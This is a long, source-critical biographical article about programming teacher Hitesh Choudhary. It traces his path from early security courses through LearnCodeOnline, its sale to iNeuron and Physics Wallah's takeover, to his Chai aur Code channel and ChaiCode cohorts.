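# Hitesh Choudhary: from LearnCodeOnline to Chai aur Code

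## How did Hitesh Choudhary come to teach programming and found LearnCodeOnline?

Hitesh Choudhary is an Indian software developer and programming teacher whose YouTube lessons, in English and later in Hindi, have drawn more than a million subscribers. They founded LearnCodeOnline (LCO), which offered low-priced programming courses, and sold it in 2022 to iNeuron, another Indian course company, where they became chief technology officer. In a biography on the course marketplace Udemy, Choudhary says they were later a senior director at Physics Wallah, a large Indian education company, and are now a full-time YouTuber.

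Hitesh Choudhary's surname has more than one spelling in print, which affects searches for this history. iNeuron (2022) used "Chaudhary" in its press release about the purchase, as did Venture Intelligence's *Edtech co iNeuron acquires learning platform Learn Code*, a summary of an Economic Times report. His own channel and course pages use "Choudhary". His Udemy biography leaves out two business names from his early career: NewDemy, a small course website, and Igneus Technologies, a training company.

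### An engineer, but not in computer science

The oldest account of Choudhary's education is probably Choudhary's own instructor biography for *Pentesting with BackTrack*, a free course on NewDemy, which begins "Trained as an Electronics Engineer". *Lecture 3*, a set of third-party notes on a much later video in which Choudhary introduces themselves to a class, specifies that the degree was in electronics and communications, not computer science. freeCodeCamp (2025), an American charity that publishes free programming lessons, instead calls Choudhary an electrical engineering student in the title of a podcast episode from 6 June 2025.

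Electrical and electronics engineering are usually separate degrees in India. In the United States, one electrical engineering department often covers both, so the podcast title may only use the term familiar to American listeners. Choudhary's own description is stronger evidence than the title, so his degree was more likely in electronics.

Choudhary's college is less certain. Learnyst's *Hitesh Choudhary*, a short speaker biography, names JECRC University in Jaipur as the place he was educated, but gives no degree or year. LCO ran on Learnyst's software, so the company had reason to know its customer, but the biography is still a single promotional page.

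### From breaking into systems to building them

Choudhary first taught computer security, particularly penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points before a criminal does. The free NewDemy course covered BackTrack, a version of the Linux operating system that came with tools for this work. BackTrack's makers replaced it with Kali Linux in 2013, which suggests that the course dates from around that year or earlier.

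The biography on that page describes Choudhary as an author, international speaker and security consultant who learned wireless security from a professor at MIT, built a wireless attack tool called Eurynomus, and advised Indian police and army intelligence. More than 2,000 professionals, from Google India, IBM, Wipro and other companies, reportedly attended a webinar. It is hard to judge how much of this is true, because the page is undated advertising copy, and the companies whose employees attended the webinar were not necessarily clients. The sales text around the biography is also careless, presenting a forecast of India's demand for security staff "by the year 2010" as if 2010 were still to come. The page is good evidence that Choudhary taught security and advertised expertise in it, but weak evidence for the consulting.

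The next period is easier to trace because the catalogue survives. NewDemy lists 42 products, of which 12 are under Choudhary's name, 26 are under Igneus Technologies, and four are from three outside teachers.

The evidence linking Choudhary to Igneus is a small detail on the sales page for an Igneus security course, NewDemy's *Be a Paid Penetration Tester n Ethical Hacker from scratch*. The page gives students without a credit card two contacts for arranging a bank transfer: Igneus's own address and Choudhary's personal one, which is labelled "site authority". So Choudhary evidently ran the site and handled payments for Igneus courses. The page doesn't establish whether they also owned Igneus. In its description of itself there, the company credits its creation to "two computer geniuses" but doesn't name them.

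Sorting the catalogue by subject roughly shows the change. The count below treats each free "lite" edition and the one bundle as separate products.

| Subject | Under Choudhary's name | Under Igneus Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Security, including Python for security work | 8 | 5 |
| General programming languages (C, C++, Java, Python, Ruby) | 3 | 11 |
| Websites and databases (HTML, CSS, JavaScript, PHP, MySQL) | 0 | 7 |
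| Apps for Apple devices (Swift) | 0 | 2 |
| Networks and Linux | 1 | 1 |

Security makes up two thirds of the courses under Choudhary's own name and about a fifth of the Igneus ones. The Igneus titles also generally look newer. Two of them teach Swift 2, a 2015 version of Apple's programming language, while Choudhary's own list still includes BackTrack. The catalogue has no dates, so this order is inferred from software versions, but it fits what others recorded. Comidoc's *Igneus Technologies*, a page from a service that tracks Udemy courses, dates the company's first Udemy content to May 2014 and its last to September 2020. The courses at the top of that list teach React, Angular and Django, all toolkits for building web applications. The security material has aged badly. Class Central's *Pentester Course* lists an introductory Igneus course on Udemy that now has "OUTDATED" in its title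 and a rating of 3.6 from 350 people.

Comidoc also counted 243,025 students for Igneus on Udemy, with 35 active courses and 14 no longer available. That is a large audience for a company that Choudhary's later biographies hardly mention. It would be wrong to credit all of it to Choudhary, because the tracker counts students per account and does not show who taught each course.

Choudhary does not appear to have explained why they moved from security to programming, but the courses suggest that the change was a small one. Igneus complains in its sales text that web development courses never mention SQL injection or cross-site scripting. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form; in cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. To explain either attack, a teacher must first explain how a database or a web page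 works, so anyone who teaches security to beginners ends up teaching a good deal of ordinary programming. One Igneus course does this openly, starting with Python "from scratch" and ending with students writing their own penetration-testing tools.

Student demand probably also favored programming. The NewDemy page offers certificates to Indian students who must show their colleges proof of summer training, and far more of those students need Java or C than wireless hacking.

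*Hitesh Choudhary*, a profile by the same note-taker who summarised the introductory video, summarises this career in one line, describing a cybersecurity analyst who became a full-stack developer, someone who builds both the part of an application that users see and the servers and databases behind it. The profile also credits Choudhary with selling several companies and with applications that reached more than 22 million users. It doesn't name the companies or applications, so the sale of LCO is the only one readers can check.

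### The English channel

Choudhary had a YouTube channel before any of the datable courses. vidIQ's *Hitesh Choudhary YouTube Kanal İstatistikleri*, a statistics page from a company that sells tools to video makers, gives 24 October 2011 as the day the channel joined YouTube. That is two and a half years before Igneus appeared on Udemy and about six before LCO. (It is the date of the account, which need not be the date of the first programming lesson.)

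The channel covered programming broadly. According to its description as of April 2025, it offers several videos a week on new frameworks, open-source products and technology news, with topics including JavaScript, Python, PHP and machine learning. The lessons often came as a series on one tool, with the code available separately. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, Choudhary keeps the files for YouTube series on React Native (for building phone apps), Go and TypeScript (both programming languages), and for a crash course in Fastify (for building web servers). The TypeScript series has 2022 in its name. Other users had made 230 copies of the Go files and 188 of the React Native ones, which suggests that at least some viewers were working through the exercises.

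In *Lecture 3*, Choudhary calls his teaching style "investigative learning". The teacher questions each line of code as it appears on the screen, runs it, and asks why it produced that output. He goes slowly and tells many stories, on the theory that listeners need time to move an idea into long-term memory. The popularity of the videos shows that people like the style, but the notes include no test of whether students learn more this way.

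By April 2022 the channel had about 700,000 subscribers, according to iNeuron's release of 19 April and Choudhary's interview with Analytics India Magazine. Both iNeuron and Choudhary had reason to exaggerate, but YouTube shows subscriber counts publicly, so they had little room to do so. vidIQ's count of 988,000 in April 2025 is also consistent with that figure. The channel gained an average of about 67,000 subscribers a year over ten and a half years, but channels rarely grow evenly, and without yearly counts we can't tell when this one grew fastest.

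Free videos bring in some money. The channel description invites sponsors, and the React Native series was "powered by" Hashnode, a blogging service for programmers. The description also asks viewers who are stuck on their code to post in the course's discussion section or try social media instead of sending an email.

### Why a YouTube teacher would build a separate course site

The fullest account of LCO's beginnings is Learnyst's *How LCO Increased its Value to Over INR 120 Crores*. Learnyst sells software that teachers use to run their own course websites, and it published this case study to attract more of them, so it benefits if readers conclude that a teacher needs such a website. Nobody proofread the page closely, and it still has filler paragraphs from the web designer's template between its sections. Still, it is the only source that sets out the reasoning step by step, and most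 of the reasoning is sound.

According to Learnyst, Choudhary started LearnCodeOnline in 2017 because students and working people in India had to travel or spend heavily to learn new technical skills. He had already been posting lessons on YouTube, which were well received, but had run into five difficulties there.

The first two concern order. A channel that grows for years accumulates many long playlists, and a beginner can't tell where to start. YouTube also has no real course format with a fixed sequence, exercises and an end. Choudhary's channel had about 1,660 videos by 2025, so the complaint is easy to believe.

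Another problem is that YouTube channel owners see totals and trends but get no list of subscribers with addresses, so a teacher can't write to the people who finished the free JavaScript lessons and offer them the next course. Marketers call the path from stranger to viewer to paying customer a sales funnel, and according to Learnyst, YouTube made it impossible to build one.

The remaining two difficulties are about money. Anyone can download a YouTube video and pass it on, and it is hard to charge for a course on a site where people expect to watch for free. Piracy matters much less while the videos are free, but it becomes serious once a teacher wants to sell similar recordings.

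Also in 2017, LCO chose Learnyst over building a site on free, open-source software, which would have meant paying a developer and a designer and renting servers. Learnyst gave LCO a website and phone apps under LCO's own name, with discussion forums, quizzes, mock tests and automatic certificates. The videos had digital rights management, a form of encryption that lets a recording play only in an approved app or browser. Learnyst, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says the encryption stopped downloads and screen recording and so raised LCO's revenue. But it gives no revenue figure from before or after, and encryption can't stop someone from filming a screen with a camera.

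Learnyst's version also leaves out NewDemy, taking Choudhary straight from YouTube to LCO in 2017. NewDemy had already been selling courses in much the same way for some time, with a free "lite" edition to draw students towards the full course and a certificate at the end. It even promises monthly live sessions to every student on its *Pentester Certification Course*. LCO looks more like a second attempt than a first, with better software and a far larger audience to send to it. It did not immediately replace the older outlets, since Igneus kept adding courses to Udemy until 2020.

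Low prices were central to LCO's pitch. Venture Intelligence described its products as affordable programming and technology courses, and Learnyst described the intended buyers as students in India and other developing countries. Neither source gives a price or a list of courses. The closest figures come from related businesses. NewDemy advertised a C course by Choudhary for one dollar, and the Igneus courses at the top of Comidoc's list had list prices of about 20 to 60 dollars on Udemy. LCO's prices may have been closer to either end of that range.

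Choudhary explained the thinking to Analytics India Magazine in 2022 while discussing his new job at iNeuron, saying that if good material is cheap enough, "the audience automatically takes care of business". This is doubtful as a general rule, since plenty of cheap, good products fail, but it makes more sense for somebody in Choudhary's position. A recorded course costs about the same to make whether a hundred people buy it or a hundred thousand, and a teacher with several hundred thousand subscribers spends little on finding buyers. Together, these conditions can make cheap courses profitable. A new teacher without a channel would have to spend more to find buyers, which Learnyst in effect concedes when it advises other teachers to build a following on YouTube before they open a site.

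In the same interview, Choudhary said LCO had 300,000 registered users. Learnyst reports a similar figure of more than 300,000 additional students enrolled, along with over 100,000 app downloads and a 4.6 rating in Google's app store. Learnyst may have got the enrollment figure from LCO, so it doesn't necessarily confirm Choudhary's number. Some registered users will have signed up for a free lesson and never come back, and there is no public count of how many paid.

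There are only anecdotes about how well the courses worked, as opposed to how many people they reached. Choudhary told Analytics India Magazine about a potato peeler in Thailand who became an app developer, a 40-year-old father in Canada who moved into web development, and a student who came to Choudhary's house to thank them after getting a job that paid 40 lakh (four million) rupees a year. The article names none of the three, and a teacher with 300,000 registered users would have a few such cases even if the typical student quit early. Choudhary also said that the whole technical team at iNeuron, which they were about to lead, had learned from their courses.

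## What happened when iNeuron bought LearnCodeOnline?

On 19 April 2022 iNeuron announced that it had bought all of LearnCodeOnline and that Choudhary would become its chief technology officer. Sudhanshu Kumar and Krish Naik had founded iNeuron in Bengaluru in 2019. It began by building software for clients and moved into teaching because its founders thought data science courses cost too much and gave students too little practice on live projects. By the time it bought LearnCodeOnline, it advertised more than 230 courses. Physics Wallah bought iNeuron, including LearnCodeOnline, eight months later.

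The first sale may not have been complete when it was announced. Uday Mishra, iNeuron's chief business officer, told Analytics India Magazine that the company was "on the verge of" buying LCO and expected to pay entirely in its own shares.

iNeuron did not give a price in its announcement. The only public figure comes from the Economic Times. Venture Intelligence summarised that report as describing an all-stock deal that valued LCO at 110 to 120 crore rupees (1.1 to 1.2 billion). Other publications have repeated the range, and Learnyst raised it to "over" 120 crore in the title of its case study, but none has a separate source.

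A valuation in shares is less reliable than a price in cash. iNeuron was a private company, so its shares had no daily market price and the two sides had to agree on what they were worth. If they had doubled their estimates of both companies, LCO's reported value would have doubled, but Choudhary would still have received the same fraction of the combined business.

### What each side gained

iNeuron gained an audience above all. It said the purchase would connect it with 4.5 million subscribers. Choudhary's channel had about 700,000 of those, and iNeuron didn't explain where the rest came from, though its founders' and teachers' own channels seem the likeliest source. Anyone who follows three channels counts three times in such a total, and none of them has to pay anything.

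In December 2022 Alakh Pandey, Physics Wallah's founder, put iNeuron's unique learners at 10,000 to 15,000 in total, according to siliconindia's *PhysicsWallah invades into upskilling with iNeuron acquisition*. That is one learner for every 300 to 450 advertised subscribers. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 300,000 registered users Choudhary had claimed for LCO in April. Pandey was probably counting only people who had paid, or leaving out LCO's users.

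iNeuron also expected to use Choudhary's relationships with more than 20 colleges overseas and more than 100 universities in India and abroad, to which it hoped to sell courses directly. It named none of them. A "relationship" could be anything from a signed contract to one guest lecture, so this part of the bargain is difficult to value.

The deal appealed to Choudhary because it brought staff and money. "When you move from individual to team, things scale up a lot," they told Analytics India Magazine. They said they would keep making YouTube videos, with more free courses and with industry experts as guests.

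### Choudhary's plans as chief technology officer

The most concrete plan was a new teaching platform. Choudhary said they were "revamping the entire platform" so that students could learn and get help on any phone or computer, and that it would open to the public within a month. Kumar wanted a similar system, one that could handle millions of learners and leave instructors free to teach. LCO, by contrast, had rented its software from Learnyst.

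It is unclear whether the platform opened on time. The Pioneer's *Jamshedpur entrepreneur sells iNeuron for Rs 250 Cr* (2023) describes live and recorded classes, round-the-clock help with questions and a job portal, so iNeuron evidently had a working system by January 2023. But the article reads like publicity for Kumar and doesn't mention Choudhary or a rebuilt platform.

Choudhary also promised good courses at very low prices. iNeuron was still advertising itself as affordable when Physics Wallah bought it, which suggests that it kept prices low, although price lists from before and after April 2022 would be better evidence. Its catalogue more than doubled between April and December, when siliconindia counted 605 courses, but some of the increase may be LCO's own courses.

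Choudhary said iNeuron was already hiring many of the students it had trained and was arranging to supply others to companies that wanted people who could work "on day one". Some of its courses came with a job guarantee, which Physics Wallah planned to remove.

The last plan was to give developers more freedom. Choudhary said the technical team was talented but overloaded, and proposed hiring more people, improving communication and giving developers clear requirements and reasonable deadlines. Choudhary, the tech department's new head, even said there was "no strong need for leadership in the tech department". This seems to have meant that programmers mostly motivate themselves and need a manager who understands their jargon and encourages them occasionally. Only people who worked on the team could say how this went in practice.

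### Physics Wallah buys iNeuron

Physics Wallah had grown by coaching teenagers for India's engineering and medical entrance exams. In 2022 investors valued it at $1.1 billion, and it began buying companies to reach other students. Pandey told siliconindia that exam coaching was no longer enough, because university courses were out of date and did not match what employers needed. Physics Wallah already had about 400,000 engineering students it could offer iNeuron's courses to.

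The sale of iNeuron took about three weeks from its first public disclosure. S Chand, a listed Indian publisher that had invested in iNeuron, told the stock exchanges on 1 December 2022 that its board had agreed to sell its stake to a buyer it did not name (*Disclosure under Regulation 30 of The SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements)*, 2022). On 21 December, S Chand reported that it had signed the final agreements and named Physics Wallah as the buyer. Physics Wallah announced the purchase the next day, according to Analytics Drift's *PhysicsWallah acquires iNeuron Intelligence for ₹250 crore to expand its upskilling offerings*. Physics Wallah's auditors count iNeuron as a subsidiary from 23 December, in a report reproduced on IIFL's *Physicswallah Ltd Auditor Reports*.

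Physics Wallah gave the price as 250 crore rupees in a press release, which TICE News published almost unchanged as *Physics Wallah inks pact with iNeuron to create job-ready programs*. The iNeuron team would join PW Skills, Physics Wallah's brand for job-skills courses, and help prepare third- and fourth-year college students for work. Pandey expected the purchase to raise Physics Wallah's headcount from 5,200 to 5,300.

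At 250 crore, Physics Wallah was paying roughly 170,000 to 250,000 rupees for each of the learners Pandey had counted, far more than a seller of cheap courses could expect to earn from most of them. It must have seen most of the value elsewhere, presumably in the teachers, the catalogue and the chance to offer both to its own students.

The press release quotes Pandey and co-founder Prateek Maheshwari and does not mention Choudhary. The Pioneer and UditVani covered the sale as a Jamshedpur success story and attributed it to Kumar alone.

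### What the prices show about Choudhary's share

siliconindia reported that Physics Wallah was buying iNeuron from S Chand for about 14 crore rupees. This is a mistake, since 14 crore is the rounded price of S Chand's stake alone. The exact figures in S Chand's filing make it possible to check the 250 crore price and to test the earlier valuation of LCO. S Chand and two of its subsidiaries held 6.05 percent of iNeuron, counting all the shares that the company had issued or promised. They had paid 6.58 crore for this stake in two instalments, in December 2021 and September 2022, and sold it for 13.80 crore.

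| Basis | Calculation | Value in crore rupees |
|---|---|---|
| All of iNeuron, at S Chand's average purchase price | 6.58 ÷ 0.0605 | about 109 |
| All of iNeuron, at S Chand's selling price | 13.80 ÷ 0.0605 | about 228 |
| All of iNeuron, as Physics Wallah announced | none | 250 |
| LCO alone, as the Economic Times reported | none | 110 to 120 |

The selling price is fairly consistent with the announced price. The remaining gap of about 22 crore could have several causes, such as different terms for different shareholders or payments that depended on later results.

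The LCO figure fits less comfortably. At the average price S Chand paid, shares worth 110 crore would have amounted to slightly more than the whole of iNeuron, which is impossible. So either the two sides priced iNeuron's shares well above S Chand's average cost, or iNeuron issued fewer shares for LCO than the reported value implies. (S Chand may also have held a different class of share from the one Choudhary was offered.)

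LCO's reported value equals 44 to 48 percent of 250 crore, but Choudhary's share of that money would also depend on how the two sides valued iNeuron. Suppose that Choudhary owned all of LCO and they valued it at 115 crore. If they also valued iNeuron at 115 crore, he would have received half of the combined company, worth 125 crore at Physics Wallah's price. If they valued iNeuron at 345 crore, he would have received a quarter, worth about 63 crore. Other owners of LCO or later share issues would change these amounts.

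S Chand and Physics Wallah announced the sale of iNeuron without giving Choudhary's shareholding just before it. The best place to look would be the records that iNeuron had to file with India's company registrar when it issued shares, though these may not be in order. Equentis' *Physicswallah Ltd IPO* lists procedural breaches of company law in iNeuron's past share allotments among the risks that Physics Wallah disclosed before its 2025 stock market listing. The sections concerned govern how a company offers new shares, and iNeuron would have needed to offer new shares to pay for LCO. The summary doesn't identify the allotments, though, so there is no good reason to assume that LCO's was one of them.

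### How iNeuron fared under its new owner

The purchase went badly for Physics Wallah. In the same list of risks, the company acknowledged that some acquisitions had not brought the benefits it expected, and it named iNeuron as an example of a company it had bought to expand. The Daily Brief's *From a YouTube channel for physics to a hot IPO*, a reading of the 2025 filing, says that iNeuron "failed".

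According to Kotak Neo's *Physicswallah's ₹3,820 Crore IPO* (2025), Physics Wallah wrote off 1,012 million rupees (about 101 crore) of goodwill and other intangible assets in the year to March 2024 because iNeuron had underperformed. The write-off came within 15 months of the purchase and equalled about 40 percent of the announced price. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets, and the buyer must write it down if the business later disappoints.

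GetMoneyRich's *5 Surprising Truths Buried in PhysicsWallah’s IPO Filing*, an investment blogger's account, gives smaller figures, with 544.15 million rupees of goodwill written off, a liability cancelled, and a net charge of 712.20 million. The net charge is larger than the goodwill write-off, although cancelling a liability should make it smaller. The figures would be consistent if Kotak Neo's 1,012 million is the full write-off, including other intangible assets, and the cancelled liability was worth about 300 million.

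A liability of that kind is often money the buyer has promised the sellers if the business meets certain targets. If that was the case here, iNeuron's former shareholders would have received about 30 crore less than the announced price, and Choudhary could have been one of them. This is only an inference from two secondary accounts, and the notes to Physics Wallah's financial statements would confirm or refute it.

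None of these accounts explains why iNeuron underperformed or separates LCO's results from the rest, so they can't show how well Choudhary did the job. GetMoneyRich reports that employee turnover across Physics Wallah peaked at 45 percent in the year to March 2024, which management attributed partly to cost cuts and the difficulty of combining the firms it had bought. Physics Wallah kept iNeuron as a legal entity, and Inc42's *PhysicsWallah DRHP* still listed it as a subsidiary in September 2025.

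### Senior director, then full-time teacher

The only known source for the senior director post is Choudhary's Udemy biography, where he gives no dates and does not describe the work. A change of title would be natural after the merger, since the iNeuron team now belonged to PW Skills and Physics Wallah had its own technology managers, but nobody involved seems to have explained it publicly.

The date of Choudhary's departure is also uncertain, but they probably left between early 2023 and mid-2025. They can hardly have joined Physics Wallah through the iNeuron deal before late December 2022. In the biography, written after they left, their larger channel has 1 million subscribers. vidIQ's count was just short of that in April 2025, so the text probably dates from around then, or somewhat earlier if Choudhary rounded up generously. In June 2025 freeCodeCamp introduced them as a "former CTO"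 and did not mention Physics Wallah.

No statement of Choudhary's reasons for leaving has surfaced. In the biography they call themselves "a retired corporate professional" but give no reason for the change. iNeuron's poor results and the upheaval at Physics Wallah may have made leaving easier, but it is just as possible that Choudhary simply preferred teaching. When they took the iNeuron job, they told Analytics India Magazine that making videos "is a part of me", and they opened a second channel, in Hindi, during the corporate years.

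## What are Chai aur Code and ChaiCode, and what does Choudhary do now?

Chai aur Code ("tea and code") is a Hindi YouTube channel that Choudhary opened on 8 November 2022, about seven months after joining iNeuron and six weeks before Physics Wallah announced it was buying iNeuron. ChaiCode is the related business, which sells live online courses and runs a community for its students. Choudhary also sells recorded courses on Udemy and still posts on the older English channel.

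### The Hindi channel

Choudhary starts the channel's description in English, then switches to Hindi in Roman letters to tell viewers not to ask for a Hindi version, since the rest can wait. The channel welcomes sponsors but refuses to advertise sports betting or "skills based" gaming apps. The courses use the same mixture of languages, which Indians call Hinglish. It suits programming well because the keywords of JavaScript and Python are English words.

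Choudhary spent about 40 seconds discussing their reasons for starting the channel in the June 2025 podcast interview with freeCodeCamp (from 33:46 in the video). They do not seem to have published a longer explanation. An obvious reason would be that many Indian students follow a technical lesson more easily in Hindi, and a teacher with 700,000 English-language subscribers could reach more of these students by teaching in it.

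JavaScript is one of the main subjects. Choudhary's GitHub account, hiteshchoudhary, features the code for a Hindi JavaScript series alongside the files for the English ones. A learner's copy of that code, lavaygarg's *JS-Doc*, links to practice projects in a sandbox, a web page where students can change and run code without installing anything.

Other learners have posted work on GitHub under the channel's name. This work includes exercises from a "30 Days of JS Challenge", Django projects, and the backend, or server side, of a video site similar to YouTube. The backend starts with accounts and logins, then adds uploads, likes, comments, replies and subscriptions. It is a sensible exercise because each feature raises a problem that working developers face, such as how to store passwords safely, where to put large files, or how to record which user liked which video.

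### How the two channels compare

The newest detailed figures come from vidIQ's *Chai aur Code* (2025) for the Hindi channel and a later page by vidIQ (2025) for the English one. The per-video and per-day figures below are calculated from those counts.

| | Hindi channel, 8 August 2025 | English channel, 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 715,000 | 1.01 million |
| Videos | 598 | about 1,700 |
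| Total views | 68.19 million | 74.08 million |
| Average views per video | about 114,000 | about 44,000 |
| Average views per day over the latest month | about 122,000 | about 22,000 |

The Hindi channel gained an average of about 22,000 subscribers a month from its opening to August 2025. The English channel gained about 8,000 a month between April 2022, when it had roughly 700,000, and April 2025, when vidIQ counted 988,000. The gap had widened by 2025, when the Hindi channel added 28,000 subscribers in the month to 8 August and the English one was adding around 4,000 a month.

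At its rate that summer, the Hindi channel was on track to match the English channel's lifetime views in late September 2025, after less than three years compared with almost fourteen for the English channel. It was also on track to pass it in subscribers around the second half of 2026.

Choudhary posted far more often on the Hindi channel, averaging about four videos a week. On the English channel, vidIQ measured one video every two weeks in April 2025, although the channel's description still promised several a week. The Hindi channel probably grew faster because of both the language and the extra videos, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

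vidIQ also estimates what the channels earn from advertising: $6,300 to $18,900 a month for the Hindi channel in August 2025, and about $850 to $2,600 for the English one in April. These numbers are less informative than they look. Dividing the daily estimates by the daily views gives the same rate for both channels, about $1.70 to $5.20 per thousand views, although advertisers usually pay different amounts to reach different audiences. By September vidIQ was using a rate nearly three times as high for the English channel. So the estimates are mostly view counts multiplied by an assumed price.

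None of these figures measures learning, since a subscriber may never finish a lesson. Many people probably subscribe to both channels.

### ChaiCode's live cohorts

ChaiCode's listings on Peerlist, a networking site for developers, describe five cohorts, which are live courses that a group of students starts and finishes together. The longest is *Full Stack Data Science 1.0*. Two Python courses, *GenAI with python for developers 1.0* and its successor, *GenAI with Python 2.0*, teach students to build applications on generative AI models, which produce text, images or code. *GenAI with JS* teaches similar material in JavaScript. *DSA with C++ 1.0* prepares students for job interviews, which often include puzzles about data structures and algorithms.

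| Cohort | Length | Price in rupees | Approximate price per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 6 months | 6,999 | 270 |
| Interview preparation with C++ | 3 months | 5,999 | 460 |
| Generative AI with Python, first run | 5 weeks | 4,999 | 1,000 |
| Generative AI with Python, second run | 5 weeks | 5,499 | 1,100 |
| Generative AI with JavaScript | 6 weeks | 8,999 | 1,500 |

The AI courses cost roughly four to six times as much per week as the data science one. ChaiCode doesn't explain the difference. The AI courses may have more class hours per week, but demand for the subject is probably part of the reason.

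Live classes have costs that recordings don't, because each one needs a teacher and a video call large enough for everyone. ChaiCode warns buyers of the first Python AI course that the price may rise after a certain number of seats because Zoom then charges more.

Even so, cohorts can bring in far more than advertising. ChaiCode has not published enrollment for its data science course, but if a thousand students joined, for example, they would pay about 7 million rupees before costs. That is around four months of the Hindi channel's advertising income at the top of vidIQ's range. A teacher therefore has reason to give away hundreds of videos to find a small number of paying students.

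Two web pages that appear to be copies of ChaiCode's home page describe more of the business, but they should be read with caution because either could be a student's exercise in rebuilding a real site. Their prices for the data science course and the first Python AI course match the Peerlist listings, and Peerlist also confirms the cash prizes. Both pages list a web development cohort at 6,999 rupees, a cohort on DevOps (the work of releasing software and keeping it running) at 4,999, and a permanent student programme called Coding Hero at 299. But one lists the web development cohort as starting on 11 January 2025 and lasting six months, while the other lists it as starting on 30 March and lasting one to two months. The second copy also repeats one Udemy course three times under slightly different names, so it is less reliable.

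According to both copies, students review each other's code through an in-house tool called Masterji, and some teach revision classes to the rest. Students can also join late-night group sessions, which ChaiCode calls a "coding hostel", and compete for "bounties", including cash and a MacBook. One student quoted on the first copy thanks Choudhary for giving away a student's fees to motivate the others. ChaiCode presumably chose that message, but it does give a specific example of a prize.

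Peer review and student-led classes help ChaiCode because a single teacher can't read the code of a thousand people every week. They also help students, since explaining a topic to others is good practice, though a beginner reviewing another beginner's code will miss mistakes that an experienced developer would catch.

ChaiCode's home page claims that 1.5 million learners trust it. The second copy of the ChaiCode page lists 950,000 and 470,000 subscribers for Choudhary's two channels, a total of 1.42 million, so the claim is probably based on a rounded subscriber total and should not be read as a customer count. According to the same page, the community on Discord, a group chat service, has more than 80,000 members.

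In *Chai Code Cohort*, a student who posts on GitHub as rohittrana names two teachers for the first web development cohort: Choudhary and Piyush Garg, another Indian developer who teaches on YouTube. The student's notes begin with a week on HTML and continue with CSS. The five Peerlist listings don't include teachers' names, so a buyer who wants Choudhary would have to check elsewhere.

### The software behind the cohorts

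ChaiCode ran its cohorts on Learnyst, which had also supplied LearnCodeOnline's website. Learnyst's "Batches" feature groups students into cohorts with milestones and live classes. *Live Webinar by Hitesh Choudhary* (2025), Learnyst's advertisement for an event on 10 April 2025, credits the feature with 80 percent higher engagement and 40 percent more enrollments at Choudhary's academy. Learnyst doesn't define engagement or give the starting figures. Enrollments might also have risen because the Hindi channel was growing quickly.

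Choudhary may be more than a customer of Learnyst. The freeCodeCamp interview has chapters called "Founding Learnist due to Payment Gateway Issues in India" and "Balancing Teaching and LMS Operations", and Learnyst sells learning management systems (LMSs). However, CEO Insights names Learnyst's co-founders as Shankar Mahesh and Shivaranjan Kumar. Chai aur Code also appears in the chapter titles as "Chai or Code", so "Learnist" may be a mishearing of "LearnCodeOnline". If Choudhary has a stake in Learnyst, the company's flattering accounts of LearnCodeOnline and ChaiCode are even less independent than an ordinary supplier's would be.

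### What a course looks like

The data science cohort has the most detailed timetable. It began on 12 April 2025, with classes from 11 am to 2 pm on Saturdays and Sundays, plus occasional extra sessions. If classes ran every weekend for six months, students got about 156 hours of live teaching at around 45 rupees an hour. They could watch recordings afterwards.

The course starts with basic Python, including loops, functions and reading files, and then introduces tools for handling tables of data and drawing charts. The statistics section that follows covers averages, probability, distributions and hypothesis testing, which is a way to judge whether a pattern in data could easily be due to chance. Students then learn machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples, followed by neural networks, language processing and generative AI. Each phase has a project.

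ChaiCode promises to teach statistics through real data and charts, without "boring" formulas or theorems. This is a good way to keep beginners interested, and a student can run a hypothesis test in Python without deriving it. But a student who doesn't understand the assumptions behind a test can easily choose the wrong one and trust a false answer. ChaiCode also promises "all" the algorithms of machine learning, which no six-month course could cover, and says it turns a person who can't code into a confident data practitioner. The timetable looks more like a broad introduction, and a student who wanted to be a data scientist would probably need more mathematics afterwards.

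Students in the interview course solve 100 programming puzzles from the site LeetCode in live classes and another 100 on their own. They watch a method and then have to use it without help, which many people who only watch videos never do.

Choudhary has talked with freeCodeCamp about the high dropout rate in computer science, the value of a financial commitment in learning, and the difference between building a "product" and a "project". ChaiCode argues for cohorts on the grounds that students who learn together finish on time. This is plausible, since deadlines and money already spent push people to continue, but ChaiCode has not published completion rates that would test the claim.

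### Recorded courses on Udemy

The Udemy courses are cheaper than the live cohorts. The web development course is priced at 399 rupees in one copy of the home page and 519 in the other, while the live cohort on the same subject is 6,999. Udemy students get about 100 hours of video but no fixed timetable. Choudhary promotes these courses on the free channels, and one of the English channel's latest videos in September 2025 carried the name of the Udemy course on AI with Python.

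Comidoc's page on the account, *Hitesh Choudhary*, had the following figures in May 2026.

| Subject | Students | Hours | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 72,800 | 100 | 4.56 |
| Generative AI with Python | 49,200 | 33 | 4.54 |
| Python | 12,500 | 30 | 4.56 |
| Docker and Kubernetes | 9,400 | 19 | 4.64 |
| Node.js | 8,800 | 37 | 4.54 |
| React and Next.js | 5,900 | 95 | 4.56 |
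| Data structures and algorithms | 3,000 | 52 | 4.63 |

Comidoc gives a total of 161,500 students, which is almost exactly the sum of the seven rows, so it appears to count twice anyone who bought two courses. Web development and generative AI account for three quarters of the total. Choudhary was still maintaining the catalogue in 2026, with updates to the web development course in January, Node.js in March and React in May.

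The first of these courses appeared in September 2024, which helps date Choudhary's return to full-time teaching. In the Udemy biography, Choudhary puts the Hindi channel at 300,000 subscribers, less than half its August 2025 figure. Choudhary therefore probably wrote the biography in 2024 and had probably left Physics Wallah by the end of that year.

The courses average 4.57 out of 5 across about 34,000 ratings. This is good evidence that many buyers were satisfied, but students can rate a course before they finish it, and those who lose interest often leave no rating. It is hard to find detailed criticism from students, or any reply from Choudhary, in reliable sources. No one has published an independent comparison of what students could do before and after a course.

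### Free courses and a talk on time management

Choudhary has also made three free courses for freeCodeCamp, whose YouTube channel had 10.9 million subscribers, more than ten times as many as his own English channel. One teaches TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers state what kind of data each part of a program expects, so that the computer can catch many mistakes before the program runs. Another covers Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code and combining several developers' work. In the third, students build a complete application with React and Appwrite, a ready-made backend that handles logins, databases and stored files.

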